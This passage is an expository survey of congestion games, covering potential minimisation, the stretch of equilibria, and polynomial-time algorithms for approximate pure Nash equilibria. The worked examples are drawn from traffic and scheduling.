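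Approximate minimisers are also useful outside games, for example in scheduling. Suppose several groups of identical jobs must run on a set of machines, and no two jobs from the same group can share a machine. If the k-th job on a machine finishes at time f(k), the sum of all completion times is Rosenthal's potential, with groups as players and machines as resources.

### Falling latencies

When latencies fall as users join, as in cost sharing, a minimum of the potential is easy to find in symmetric games. Some minimum has all players on the same strategy, so it is enough to try each strategy in turn. To prove this, let each player's total in a given state be the sum of the running averages g on her resources. These totals add up to Φ. If everyone switches to the strategy of the player with the lowest total, the averages on her resources can only fall, so no player's new total exceeds that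 lowest total, and the potential does not increase.

Without symmetry, finding a minimum of the potential is NP-hard even if each player chooses between two single resources and all resources have the same latency function. Bilò and colleagues prove this by a reduction from vertex cover, the problem of choosing as few vertices of a graph as possible so that every edge has a chosen endpoint. Each edge becomes a player who must pick one of its endpoints, and each vertex becomes a resource with latency 1 for a lone user and 0 for two or more. The potential is then the number of vertices in use, so its minimum is the size of the smallest vertex cover.

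If each player picks one resource, possibly from more than two, and latencies may differ, minimizing the potential includes set cover as a special case. Set cover is the problem of finding the cheapest collection of sets that together contain every element. The players are the elements, and each set is a resource whose latency is the set's price with one user and zero with more. Bilò and colleagues give an algorithm for games with single-resource strategies that comes within a factor H_n of the minimum potential, and they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better factor unless P = NP.

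## How far above the minimum can the potential of an equilibrium be?

A nearly minimal potential does not guarantee that every player is nearly content. This section asks the reverse question of how far above the minimum the potential can be when every player is content. At an equilibrium, no single switch lowers the potential, but a series of switches may reach a lower value.

Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi use the term stretch for the largest ratio, over a class of games, of the potential at an equilibrium to the minimum potential of the same game. The same definition works for q-approximate equilibria, and the stretch never decreases as q grows because every state that qualifies for a smaller q still qualifies.

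The stretch is infinite if latencies can jump. In the two-driver game, let each direct road have latency 1 with one driver and M with two, and let the connecting streets s and t have latency M − 1. When both drivers detour, each has a total latency of 1 + (M − 1) = M and would still have M after switching alone to the direct road, so the state is an equilibrium. Its potential is 2M and the minimum is 2. The ratio M can be arbitrarily large, so a finite bound requires some restriction on the latencies.

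### Linear latencies: at most twice the minimum

With linear latencies the potential at an equilibrium is never more than twice the minimum. Caragiannis and colleagues prove this with an inequality about whole numbers:

n·o ≤ n²/2 − n/2 + o² for all whole numbers n, o ≥ 0.

The inequality is obvious for n = 0, and for n = 1 it reduces to o ≤ o², which holds for integers. If n is at least 2, then n²/2 − n/2 is at least n²/4, and the inequality follows from (n/2 − o)² ≥ 0. It can fail for fractions. For example, if n = 1 and o = 1/2, the left side is 1/2 and the right side is 1/4.

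Let S be an equilibrium and S_min a state of lowest potential. A resource has latency ax + b, with n users in S and o users in S_min. Each sum below runs over all resources.

1. No player gains by switching alone to her strategy in S_min. On each resource there she would meet at most n + 1 users, counting herself. Adding up over the players gives C(S) ≤ sum of o · (a(n + 1) + b), which is the Nash inequality with the potential minimiser in place of the social optimum.
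2. Twice the potential is C(S) + L(S), where L(S), the total the players would pay on empty roads, is the sum of (a + b)n. Hence 2Φ(S) ≤ sum of [ a(no + o + n) + b(o + n) ].
3. By the whole-number inequality, no + o + n is at most n(n + 1)/2 + o(o + 1).
4. The terms with n are now a · n(n + 1)/2 + bn, which add up to Φ(S). The terms with o are a · o(o + 1) + bo, which add up to at most 2Φ_min. So 2Φ(S) ≤ Φ(S) + 2Φ_min, and therefore Φ(S) ≤ 2Φ_min.

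The two-driver game attains the bound, since the potential is 4 when both drivers detour and the minimum is 2. Every step of the proof is then an equality, because the direct roads have n = o = 1 and the connecting streets have n = 1 and o = 0. The ratio can be close to 2 even if the drivers are not indifferent. With latency 0.99x on the connecting streets, it is 1.99.

The ring of players that reaches the price of anarchy of 5/2 also has an equilibrium with twice the minimum potential. In that equilibrium, each player pays 5 for her three resources and would pay 3 for them if alone, so her share of the potential is (5 + 3)/2 = 4. When all players use their short strategies, each player's share is 2.

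If S is only a q-approximate equilibrium, a factor q enters at the first step. Since q is at least 1, L(S) is also at most q · L(S), and the same algebra gives 2Φ(S) ≤ q · (Φ(S) + 2Φ_min). For q below 2 this rearranges to

Φ(S) ≤ 2q/(2 − q) · Φ_min.

The factor is about 2.04 at q = 1.01, 2.44 at q = 1.1 and 6 at q = 1.5. Some of that increase may be due to the proof giving a looser bound as q grows. If the connecting streets have latency (2q − 1)x, each detouring driver has a total latency of 2q and could switch to a route with latency 2, so the state is a q-approximate equilibrium. Its potential is 4q, which is 2q times the minimum. At q = 1.1 that ratio is 2.2, somewhat below the proved bound of 2.44.

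The bound also applies to any group of players while everyone else stays frozen, because the group's latencies are still linear.

### A rough bound for polynomials

For polynomial latencies of degree d, the price of anarchy gives a quick bound. The potential never exceeds the social cost, and the social cost is at most d + 1 times the potential. If PoA stands for the price of anarchy, then at any equilibrium S

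Φ(S) ≤ C(S) ≤ PoA · C(S_opt) ≤ PoA · C(S_min) ≤ (d + 1) · PoA · Φ_min.

Caragiannis and colleagues use this chain for all q-approximate equilibria with q up to 2. The price of anarchy of such states is d^O(d), meaning at most d raised to some constant multiple of d, and multiplying it by the extra factor d + 1 still gives d^O(d).

The chain also helps in the linear case when q is close to 2, because the bound 2q/(2 − q) goes to infinity there. With linear latencies, 2-approximate equilibria cost at most about 7.33 times the social optimum, so their potential is at most about 14.7 times the minimum.

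Conversely, the price of anarchy is at most d + 1 times the stretch. For any equilibrium S, C(S) ≤ (d + 1) · Φ(S), and Φ(S) is at most the stretch times Φ_min. The bound follows because Φ_min ≤ Φ(S_opt) ≤ C(S_opt). The two quantities are therefore within a factor d + 1 of each other, and since the price of anarchy grows roughly like (d/log d)^d, the stretch must also grow very fast with the degree.

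### A bound that holds in every state

Feldotto, Gairing and Skopalik (2014), in *Bounding the Potential Function in Congestion Games and Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria*, proved a sharper and more general result. For any state S of a game with non-decreasing latencies,

Φ(S) ≤ Ψ · Φ_min + (the sum of what each player could save by switching alone).

The factor Ψ depends only on the class of latency functions. At an equilibrium no player can reduce their latency by switching strategies alone, so the last term is zero and the stretch is at most Ψ.

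According to Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi, the original proof uses a path-cycle decomposition. Such a decomposition generally compares two states by drawing an arrow from a resource that a player leaves to one that she joins. Arrows that meet at a resource join to form either cycles, which leave the number of users on every resource unchanged, or paths, which remove one user from the first resource and add one to the last.

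In the two-driver game, switching from both detours to both direct routes gives an arrow from r2 to r1 for driver 1 and an arrow from r1 to r2 for driver 2, which together form a cycle. Each driver also drops a connecting street without joining another. The cycle explains why the drivers are stuck. If either driver switched alone, moving between r1 and r2 would raise her cost there from 1 to 2, but when both switch, the number of drivers on each stays the same.

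A later proof by Feldotto (2018), in *Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Congestion, Opinion Formation and Facility Location Games*, needs no arrows and works one resource at a time. Let Ψ be the smallest number such that, for every latency function f in the class and all whole numbers n and o,

[f(1) + ... + f(n)] + o · f(n + 1) − n · f(n) ≤ Ψ · [f(1) + ... + f(o)].

We sum this over all resources, where n and o are the numbers of players using the resource in S and in S_min. The first brackets sum to Φ(S) and the last ones to Φ_min. The terms n · f(n) sum to C(S), and the terms o · f(n + 1) sum to at least the sum of the costs that players would have by each switching alone to her strategy in S_min. So Φ(S), minus the sum of the players' cost reductions from these switches, is at most Ψ · Φ_min. No player can reduce her cost more by this switch than by her best one, which gives the theorem.

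The theorem also gives a lower bound on the minimum potential, which can be NP-hard to compute. Suppose latencies are linear, so Ψ = 2, and a state has potential 10,000. If the players' best individual savings add up to 500, the minimum is at least (10,000 − 500)/2 = 4,750. Checking this bound only requires computing each player's best response.

For a q-approximate equilibrium, each player can save at most a fraction 1 − 1/q of her cost, so the savings add up to at most (1 − 1/q) · C(S). With polynomials of degree d, that is at most (1 − 1/q)(d + 1) · Φ(S), and the theorem becomes

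Φ(S) ≤ Ψ / (1 − (d + 1)(1 − 1/q)) · Φ_min

as long as the denominator is positive. For d = 1 and Ψ = 2 this is 2q/(2 − q) again. For quadratic latencies and q = 1.01, the factor rises only from 6 to about 6.18. For arbitrary latencies the social cost can be n times the potential, so Feldotto lets q approach 1 as the number of players grows.

### The factors for degrees 1 to 5

For polynomials with non-negative coefficients, we only need to check the powers x^i up to degree d, because both sides of the inequality are linear in the coefficients. In degrees 1 to 5, the worst case has one user in the minimiser (o = 1) and a small number n of users in the equilibrium. With f(x) = x^d, the factor is then f(1) + ... + f(n) + f(n + 1) − n · f(n). The last column gives d + 1 times the price of anarchy, computed from values that Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi list.

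| Degree | Worst n | f(1) + ... + f(n) | Gap | Factor Ψ | Rough bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 28.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 20 | 166 |
| 4 | 3 | 98 | 13 | 111 | 1,338 |
| 5 | 3 | 276 | 295 | 571 | 8,484 |

We can show that all five factors are exact by enlarging the two-driver game. Suppose there are n + 1 drivers, each with a home road of latency f(x) = x^d. A driver can use either her own home road or everyone else's home roads plus a private street whose constant latency is the gap in the table. If all drivers choose the second option, each home road has n users, and each driver's total latency is n · f(n) plus the gap, which equals f(n + 1). Switching to her own home road would also give her latency f(n + 1), since n drivers already use it. So the state is an equilibrium, and its potential is Ψ times the potential when everyone uses her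 own home road.

The example with quadratic latencies has three drivers. Each has latency 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 on the long route and would also have latency 9 on the home route, so the long routes form an equilibrium. The potential there is 3 × (5 + 1) = 18, six times the minimum of 3.

This needs a nonnegative gap, since a road can't have negative latency. Feldotto puts a similar condition on a matching lower bound and notes that some polynomials violate it. The lowest degree at which this happens is 6. There the formula gives 4,131 with n = 4, but 4 · 4^6 = 16,384 is more than 5^6 = 15,625, so an equilibrium of this kind can't have four users per road. The best such game has n = 3 and a ratio of 2,703, so the example does not reach the bound.

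### Roads that already take time when empty

These large factors come from roads with almost no latency when empty. With latency x + 9, a second user raises a road's latency only from 10 to 11, and the factor is 1.1. Feldotto's factors for x + c follow the pattern 1 + 1/(c + 1). For (x + c)² the factor falls from 6 at c = 0 to 2.75 at c = 1 and about 1.42 at c = 5. For (x + 5)^5 the factor is about 3.5, compared with 571 for x^5.

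Feldotto gives traffic networks as an example of games with such offsets. A road takes time to drive even when it is empty, so we can infer little about typical traffic from the worst cases in the table. Those cases matter for a guarantee that must hold in every game of the class, and they explain why the guarantee is so much worse for quadratic latencies than for linear ones.

Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi lower the stretch another way, by letting players respond to altered costs. *Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (2011) bounds the potential of approximate equilibria when players have different weights.

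### Games where every equilibrium is a minimum

In symmetric singleton games the stretch is 1, because all equilibria have the same potential. The players at an equilibrium always hold the places with the lowest costs, as the ten travellers did when choosing between two roads. At a q-approximate equilibrium, an occupied place costs at most q times as much as any unoccupied one, so the potential is at most q times the minimum.

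Both conditions are needed. Suppose driver 1 can take a slow road with constant latency 2 or a shared road with latency x, where x is the number of drivers on it. Driver 2 can take the shared road or a private road with constant latency 1. If driver 1 takes the slow road and driver 2 the shared one, neither can gain by switching, and the potential is 3. If driver 1 takes the shared road and driver 2 the private one, the potential is 2.

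Symmetry without single-resource strategies does not guarantee that every equilibrium minimizes the potential either. Suppose two drivers travel from s to t, either through a junction or on a direct road of constant latency 3. Before the junction they choose between road A, with constant latency 2, and road B, with latency x when x drivers use it. After the junction they choose between road C, with constant latency 2, and road D, with latency x. If one driver takes A and D and the other takes B and C, each has latency 3 and neither can reduce it by switching alone. This equilibrium has potential 6, but the minimum is 5, with one driver on B and D and the other on the direct road. Moving one unit of traffic from A and C to the direct road would lower the potential, but no single driver uses both A and C.

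Fotakis (2008) studied extension-parallel networks, where this obstacle can't arise. In these networks, which include parallel roads between two points, every path contains an edge that no other path uses. Suppose that moving one unit of traffic from a stretch P to another stretch Q between the same two junctions would lower the potential. Some edge on P belongs to only one complete route, so any driver on that edge uses the whole of P. She could switch to Q herself, and her saving would equal the fall in the potential. So when all drivers share a start and a destination, a state where no driver can save in this way is a global minimum.

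## How does low potential in groups of players produce an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time?

With linear latencies, the potential of an equilibrium is at most twice the minimum, and the same bound holds for any group of players when the other players' strategies are fixed. Caragiannis and colleagues used this fact in an algorithm first published in 2011. It starts from a carefully chosen state and lets the players move in a prescribed order. After polynomially many moves, it stops at a (2 + ε)-approximate equilibrium if latencies are linear, and at a d^O(d)-approximate equilibrium if they are polynomials of degree d. Before 2011, efficient algorithms existed only for special cases such as symmetric games.

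### Solo costs, and why their spread is the difficulty

Imagine that player u has the game to herself. Her best strategy on empty roads is her solo strategy, and its cost ℓ_u, a sum of latencies f_e(1), is her solo cost. It tells us a lot about what she will pay in the full game:

- She can never pay less than ℓ_u, whatever strategy she uses, because latencies never fall as users join.
- Her solo strategy can never cost her more than n^d · ℓ_u, because n users raise a polynomial latency of degree d to at most n^d times its value for one user.

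(If ℓ_u is 0, every road in her solo strategy has latency 0 for any number of users, since the coefficients are non-negative. She can stay there for good, and we can leave her out.)

If all the solo costs are of similar size, a simple method finds an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time. Every player starts on her solo strategy, and players then make q-moves, with q = 1 + η for some small η. The initial potential is at most the players' total cost, which is at most n^(d+1) times the highest solo cost. Each q-move lowers the mover's cost, and hence the potential, by more than η times her new cost, which is at least the lowest solo cost. If the highest solo cost is r times the lowest, there can be at most n^(d+1) · r/η moves. For 100 drivers with linear latencies, r = 100 and η = 0.01, the bound is 100 million moves, and the result is a 1.01-approximate equilibrium.

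But r can be exponentially large in the length of the game's description, so the algorithm has to deal with players whose costs are on very different scales.

Suppose we sort the players into blocks by solo cost and let the blocks make their q-moves one after another, starting with the highest costs. This works well if the blocks are far apart in solo cost. It fails when the solo costs decrease without a gap, because two players with nearly the same solo cost may fall in different blocks. The one who moves later can then disturb the earlier player as much as any member of the earlier player's own block could.

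### The algorithm

Caragiannis and colleagues handle the boundaries by letting each block move in two consecutive phases, with a different rule in each phase. For n players and latencies of degree at most d, let η = n^(−ψ), where ψ is any positive constant. A larger ψ gives a better approximation but allows more moves.

1. Set q = 1 + η. Let θ be an upper bound on the stretch of q-approximate equilibria, such as 2q/(2 − q) for linear latencies. Set p = 1/(1/θ − 2η), which is slightly more than θ.
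2. Compute every player's solo cost. Let b_1 be the highest one, and let each further boundary be b_(i+1) = b_i/g, where g = 2^(d+1) · n^(d+1)/η². Block i contains the players whose solo cost is at most b_i but more than b_(i+1).
3. Put every player on her solo strategy.
4. In phase i, let the players of block i make p-moves and the players of block i + 1 make q-moves, one player at a time and always to her best response, until nobody in either block has such a move. Everyone else stays put.
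5. Do this for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, skipping any phase in which both blocks are empty, until the last block has finished its p-moves.

Each block of players keeps its solo strategies until the phase in which the block above it finishes moving. In that phase, its players may make almost any improving move. In the next phase, they may move only if they can cut their costs by more than a factor of p, which for linear latencies means by slightly more than half. After that they never move again. The first block skips the earlier phase and makes only the moves that meet the p threshold.

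### Why a settled block has little potential left to release

When a block has finished its q-moves, it is in a q-approximate equilibrium as long as no other players move. Its potential is then at most θ times the lowest value the block could reach. The same is true of any smaller group within the block.

In the next phase, members of the block move only if they can cut their costs by more than a factor of p. If the players who moved had a sizeable potential between them, that potential would fall by a factor of about p. But it cannot fall by more than a factor of θ, which is smaller than p. So the players who move must have very little potential between them when the phase starts. As Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi write, by the time a block makes its p-moves, "there is not much potential left to move". A group with so little potential can hardly change anyone else's cost.

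This works because of the larger factor p. Suppose that a block contains the two drivers from the earlier examples and has settled with both on their detours. They would have started on the direct roads and stayed there if left alone, but other traffic may have pushed them out. Suppose also that driver 1's detour includes a minor road with latency 0.01x. Her total latency is 2.01, and going direct would reduce it to 2, which is not a q-move for q = 1.01. Now two drivers from the next block join the minor road, and her latency rises to 2.03. If q-moves were still allowed, she would go direct. Driver 2's latency would then be 3, and he could reduce it to 1 by going direct, so he would move as well. A rise of 0.02 in driver 1's latency would have cut the pair's potential by about half and moved both drivers onto roads that earlier blocks may be using. With p = 2.1, both drivers stay on their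 detours.

The factor of about 2 in the result comes from the boundaries between blocks. If at least one empty block separated any two occupied ones, the players in each block could make q-moves until they were nearly in an exact equilibrium, and later blocks would be too small to upset it.

### An example at three scales

Suppose nine drivers are split into three groups of three. Each driver chooses between a road shared by their group and a private detour with constant latency. In the top group, the road has latency 1,000,000x when x drivers use it, and each detour has latency 1,100,000. The middle group's latencies are a thousandth of these, 1,000x for the road and 1,100 for each detour. The bottom group's are x and 1.1. Let p = 2.1 and q = 1.01.

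In this example, the proof's formula gives g a value over three million, which would put all nine drivers in one block. To show how the phases work, we instead treat each group as its own block.

In her group's units, a driver would have a delay of 1 if she were alone on her shared road and 1.1 on the detour. All nine drivers therefore start on the shared roads, where each has a delay of 3 in those units.

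| Phase | Top group | Middle group | Bottom group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p-moves: one driver leaves | q-moves: two drivers leave | frozen |
| 2 | finished | p-moves: nobody moves | q-moves: two drivers leave |
| 3 | finished | finished | p-moves: nobody moves |

In phase 1, any driver in the top group can cut her cost from 3 to 1.1, a factor of 2.73, and one of them does. The other two now have a cost of 2 each. Either could cut it to 1.1, but that is a factor of 2/1.1 = 1.82, which is less than 2.1, so they stay.

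In the middle group the threshold is 1.01. After the first driver leaves, a second can still improve her cost by a factor of 1.82, so she leaves too. The third then has the road to herself, at a cost of 1. Nobody can improve further, since a driver returning from her detour would have a cost of 2. The bottom group makes the same moves one phase later.

In its own units, a group has potential 6 with all three drivers on the shared road, 4.1 with two, and 3.2, the minimum, with one. The p-phases of the middle and bottom groups are empty because the q-moves have already brought both groups to the minimum, so their potential can't fall further. The top group stops at 4.1, which is 28% above its minimum.

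The final state is a 1.82-approximate equilibrium, and the two lower groups are in an exact equilibrium. The groups share no roads in this example, so the top group could safely have made q-moves too, which would have avoided the loss. The algorithm doesn't allow this because those moves could be unsafe in games where the groups interact.

The two groups interact if the top group's shared route also runs along the bottom group's road. After phase 1, the two top drivers who stayed each have a cost of 2,000,005, because five drivers are on that small road. In phase 2, a bottom driver has a cost of 5 there and could switch to a route with a cost of 1.1, and this time all three leave. The top drivers' costs fall to 2,000,002, and switching could still reduce them by a factor of at most 1.82. The high-cost players go first because their choices changed what the whole bottom group did, while the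 bottom group's moves changed the top drivers' costs by only about one part in a million.

### The proof that the movers have little potential

Take any phase i from the second onwards, and let S be the state at its start and T the state at its end. Let R be the group of players who move at least once in the phase. Some of them belong to block i; call this group H. The others are newcomers from block i + 1, who have not moved before. The key lemma of Caragiannis and colleagues is that

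Φ_R(S) ≤ η · b_i/2^d.

For linear latencies and η = 0.01, the movers' potential at the start of the phase is thus at most 0.5% of the block's upper boundary b_i.

The proof uses two preliminary facts. The first is that the newcomers' costs are low. Each newcomer has a solo strategy that never costs more than n^d · b_(i+1), so their solo strategies together never cost more than W = n^(d+1) · b_(i+1), which equals η² · b_i/2^(d+1) by the choice of g.

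The other concerns the last moves. Let c(u) be player u's cost just after her last move in the phase. Then Φ_R(T) is at most the sum of c(u) over all the movers. To see this, let the players arrive one at a time, first those who did not move and then the movers in the order of their last moves. When u made her last move, all the players before her in this order were already using their final strategies. So c(u) is at least her cost on arrival, and the movers' costs on arrival add up to Φ_R(T).

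Now suppose that the lemma is false, so that Φ_R(S) is more than η · b_i/2^d, which equals 2W/η. Write P for Φ_H(S).

1. The potential of R is at most the sum of the potentials of H and the newcomers, and the newcomers' potential at the start is at most W. So P is more than 2W/η − W, which is at least W/η. In other words, W is less than ηP, and the newcomers are negligible next to H.
2. The last move of each player in H was a p-move, so it saved her more than (p − 1) · c(u) and lowered Φ_R by the same amount. No other move raised Φ_R. Hence (p − 1) times the sum of c(u) over H is at most Φ_R(S) − Φ_R(T), which is less than (1 + η)P − Φ_R(T).
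3. Each newcomer's last move was a best response, so she paid no more than her solo strategy would have cost. The newcomers' values of c(u) therefore add up to at most W, which is less than ηP. Adding the two groups and using the fact about last moves gives

   Φ_R(T) < ηP + [(1 + η)P − Φ_R(T)]/(p − 1),

   which rearranges to Φ_R(T) < (1/p + η) · P.
4. Starting from T, put the newcomers back on their solo strategies. Each of these switches raises the potential of R by at most what the player pays after it, so by less than ηP in total. In the resulting state the potential of R, and therefore also that of H, is less than (1/p + 2η) · P. By the definition of p, this is P/θ.
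5. That state differs from S only in the strategies of H. So the players in H could have reduced their own potential from P to less than P/θ while everyone else stayed as in S. But S is the end of phase i − 1, when block i had just finished its q-moves. By the definition of θ, P is at most θ times the lowest potential that H could reach. This is a contradiction.

The fifth step applies the stretch bound to a group whose membership depends on what happens later, so the bound must hold for every group. It does, because freezing some players always leaves a congestion game with latencies of the same type.

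### The number of moves

In phase 1, the movers start with potential at most n^(d+1) · b_1. Each of them has a solo cost above b_3, so she always pays more than b_3, and every move she makes lowers the potential by more than η · b_3. Because b_1 is g² times b_3, phase 1 has at most

n^(d+1) · g²/η = 2^(2d+2) · n^(5ψ+3d+3)

moves. This is also where q has to be strictly greater than 1. If the players could make any improving move, some moves might lower the potential by almost nothing, and the count would break down.

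The key lemma bounds the movers' potential at the start of a later phase by η · b_i/2^d, and every move lowers that potential by more than η · b_(i+2). Each later phase therefore has at most g²/2^d = 2^(d+2) · n^(4ψ+2d+2) moves. There are at most 2n phases, since each occupied block takes part in at most two. The first phase's bound dominates the sum, so the total number of moves is O(n^(5ψ+3d+3)) for a fixed degree d.

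The bound is polynomial but huge. With linear latencies it is 16 · n^6/η^5, so 100 drivers and η = 0.001 give about 10^28 moves. The actual number may usually be far smaller; the nine drivers above needed five. The blocks are also very wide. With the same numbers, g is 4 · 10^10, so a trip that takes one second on empty roads would be in the same block as one that takes 1,200 years. In any realistic traffic game all the players would be in a single block, and the simple method with q-moves alone would give a better result. The blocks make the guarantee hold for every game, including those with extreme differences in scale.

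### How far the settled players drift

Suppose player u is in block t. At the end of phase t she has no p-move, and she never moves again. In each later phase j she is a bystander. By the bystander lemma, the moves in that phase raise her cost by at most Φ_R and lower the cost of any alternative by at most 2^d · Φ_R, where Φ_R is the movers' potential at the start of the phase. By the key lemma, both changes are at most η · b_j.

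The boundaries shrink so quickly that b_(t+1) + b_(t+2) + ... is at most 2 · b_(t+1). Over all the later phases, then, her cost rises by at most 2η · b_(t+1), and the cost of an alternative falls by at most the same amount. Her solo cost is above b_(t+1), so whatever strategy she considers, she would pay more than b_(t+1) for it. If A is the cost of an alternative in the final state, it was at most A + 2ηA at the end of phase t, and her own cost was then at most p times that. Her final cost is therefore at most

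p · (A + 2ηA) + 2ηA ≤ p(1 + 4η) · A.

The last step uses only that p is at least 1. No later phase can affect players in the last occupied block, and they have no p-move when the algorithm stops. So the final state is a p(1 + 4η)-approximate equilibrium.

The definition of g includes the factor 2^d to cancel the 2^d from the bystander lemma in this step. Without it, the costs of a driver's alternatives could change by 2^d times as much as her own cost.

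### The guarantee

For linear latencies, θ is 2q/(2 − q), and the factors work out as follows.

| η | q | θ | p | Final factor p(1 + 4η) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 2.040 | 2.127 | 2.212 |
| 0.001 | 1.001 | 2.004 | 2.012 | 2.020 |
| 0.0001 | 1.0001 | 2.0004 | 2.0012 | 2.0020 |

The final factor is close to 2 + 20η. To get a (2 + ε)-approximate equilibrium we can therefore take η to be about ε/20, and the number of moves is then polynomial in n and 1/ε. (The formula for p makes sense only if 2η is less than 1/θ, which for linear latencies means η below about 0.17.)

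For polynomials of degree d, Caragiannis and colleagues use the rough stretch bound of d^O(d) obtained from the price of anarchy. Both p and the final factor are only slightly larger, so the guarantee is also d^O(d). A short summary, *Computing Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues, 2012), gives the more precise bound d^(d+o(d)), where o(d) is a term that grows more slowly than d.

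The algorithm uses the stretch only through θ, so anyone who proves a better bound on the stretch can use it in step 1. Feldotto and colleagues did this in 2014, and their factor Ψ gives a guarantee of Ψ + ε, which is 6 + ε for quadratic latencies.

Even a sharp bound on the stretch can overstate how much players in the final state could save. In the example, the factor p was 2.1, but the worst-off drivers ended at 1.82. The factor p is an upper limit, and how close any player comes to it depends on the game.

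### What the proof needs from the game

Non-negative coefficients ensure that a road with n users costs each of them at most n^d times what it costs a lone user, so solo costs are a fair guide to actual costs. They also ensure that one more user multiplies a road's cost by at most 2^d, and that the stretch is finite. Linear latencies with negative offsets, for which the problem is PLS-complete, can violate all three properties. For example, a road may have zero cost for a lone user but a high cost for two, so a player's solo cost is no guide to her actual cost.

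Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi extend the method to arbitrary non-decreasing latencies. They replace n^d with Δ, the largest ratio f_e(n)/f_e(1) of any road, and their bound on the number of moves grows with Δ³. This bound stays polynomial when the latencies are polynomials of fixed degree, but Δ can be exponentially large when latencies jump, so their result is compatible with the hardness of the general problem.

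The algorithm also relies on all players having the same weight. It can fix the blocks at the start because the cost of any one strategy then changes by at most a factor of n^d while the algorithm runs. Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues explain in *Computing approximate pure Nash equilibria in weighted congestion games* that no such bound holds when one heavy player can slow a road as much as thousands of light ones. Their algorithm for that case uses the players' current costs to decide who may move.

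The number of moves does not depend on the number of roads or strategies, but the running time includes the time to find a best response for some player at each step. In a road network, a shortest-path computation finds a driver's best response even if she has exponentially many routes, and her solo strategy is a shortest path on empty roads.

The proof needs players to switch to best responses, not just to any strategy that lowers their cost enough. Suppose a newcomer's cost has risen to 50 because others joined her roads, and her solo strategy would cost 5. If she could switch to a strategy that costs 40, the third step of the proof would fail, because it relies on newcomers ending up with costs no higher than those of their solo strategies.

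The method also depends on the starting state. The newcomers in each phase have low potential because they have kept their solo strategies since the beginning. From a badly chosen starting state, their costs could be far above their solo costs. For cut games and similar games, where each player chooses among a few values to satisfy as many weighted constraints as possible, Caragiannis and colleagues later showed that a polynomially long sequence of improving moves leads from any initial state to an approximate equilibrium.

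### What the players pay in total

The algorithm makes no attempt to keep the social cost low, but an approximate equilibrium cannot be arbitrarily wasteful. For linear latencies, the exact price of anarchy of α-approximate equilibria that Christodoulou and colleagues proved comes to

11α/(5 − α)

when α is between 4/3 and 9/4. At α = 2 this is 22/3, or about 7.33, and at α = 2.02 it is about 7.46, so the algorithm's output costs at most a little over 7.33 times the social optimum when ε is small.

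The bound covers every state with that approximation factor, including states the algorithm would never produce, so the true worst case for its output may be lower. In the example, the top group ends with two drivers on the shared road and one on a detour, for a total cost of 5.1 in the group's own units. Its optimum is 3.2, with one driver on the shared road. The other two groups are at their optimum, but their costs are so small that the total for all nine drivers is still about 1.59 times the minimum.

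## Can the factor of 2 for linear latencies be improved?

Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi lowered the factor from slightly above 2 to 1.61 + ε in 2020. The earlier block algorithm guarantees every player a factor slightly above the stretch, which is exactly 2 for linear latencies. The two-driver game attains this stretch, so a sharper analysis of the same moves would not help. When Caragiannis and colleagues published the algorithm, they believed their factor was close to the best possible and doubted that anyone could get arbitrarily close to an exact equilibrium in polynomial time. Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi improved the factor by letting the players settle in a state that has low potential but need not be close to any equilibrium of the real game.

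### Settling under altered latencies

Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi leave the block algorithm's p-moves unchanged. For the q-moves, with which a block first settles, they have players compare strategies using an altered function f' in place of each latency function f. The algorithm uses f' only to decide who moves and where, and the players' actual latencies are still given by f.

For a road with latency x, suitable altered latencies for one, two, three and four users are about 1.61, 2.22, 3.06 and 4. In the two-driver game, a driver's detour has an altered latency of 1.61 + 1.61 = 3.22. Her direct road, which she would share with the other driver, has an altered latency of 2.22, so she switches to it. The other driver's detour then has an altered latency of 3.83, compared with 1.61 for his direct road, so he switches too, and the potential falls from 4 to its minimum of 2.

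With the true latencies, a newcomer's delay on a road with one driver is twice the delay on an empty road. With the altered latencies, it is only 1.38 times as long, so drivers are more willing to take a short route that someone else is using. Their reluctance to do so kept both drivers on their detours under the true latencies.

### A linear program chooses the latencies

The altered latencies have to satisfy an inequality on each resource. Suppose that z frozen players use the resource, along with n members of some group F in the present state S and m members of F in another state S*, where the frozen players stay put. The requirement is

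[f(z+1) + ... + f(z+n)] + m · f'(z+n+1) − n · f'(z+n) ≤ λ · [f(z+1) + ... + f(z+m)]

for all whole numbers n, m and z. With f' = f and z = 0, this is the inequality that Feldotto used to bound the stretch. Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi call a game that satisfies it strongly smooth with respect to the potential, after a condition that Tim Roughgarden had formulated for the price of anarchy.

Adding up over the resources turns the first bracket into Φ_F(S) and the last into Φ_F(S*). The middle terms add up to at least the total altered cost that the members of F would have if each switched alone to her strategy in S*, minus their total altered cost now. (This assumes that f' never falls as users join.) If nobody in F can gain by switching under f', that difference is not negative, and so

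Φ_F(S) ≤ λ · Φ_F(S*).

λ now does the job that the stretch did before, and the algorithm computes a (λ + ε)-approximate equilibrium.

The true latencies are known, so the only unknowns are λ and the values f'(1), f'(2) and so on. They appear only linearly, so finding the smallest λ is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Each resource has its own program, which depends only on its latency function and the number of players.

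For latency x, a few of the constraints already show how low λ can go:

1. With n = 0, m = 1 and z = 0, f'(1) ≤ λ.
2. With n = 1, m = 1 and z = 0, f'(2) ≤ f'(1) + λ − 1, which is at most 2λ − 1.
3. With n = 2, m = 1 and z = 0, f'(3) ≤ 2f'(2) + λ − 3, which is at most 5λ − 5.
4. With n = 3, m = 2 and z = 0, 2f'(4) ≤ 3f'(3) + 3λ − 6, which is at most 18λ − 21.
5. With n = 1, m = 0 and z = 3, f'(4) ≥ 4.

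The last two give 18λ − 21 ≥ 8, so λ is at least 29/18, or about 1.611, which is the 1.61 in the theorem. The altered latencies in the two-driver example make every step here an equality.

In principle the program has infinitely many constraints. For polynomials up to degree 5, Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi show that it is enough to optimise the altered latencies for up to 150 users. Beyond that, a fixed multiple of the true latency works, which is about 1.27x for latency x. The resulting guarantees are much better than the earlier ones, which came from Caragiannis and colleagues for degree 1 and Feldotto and colleagues for the others:

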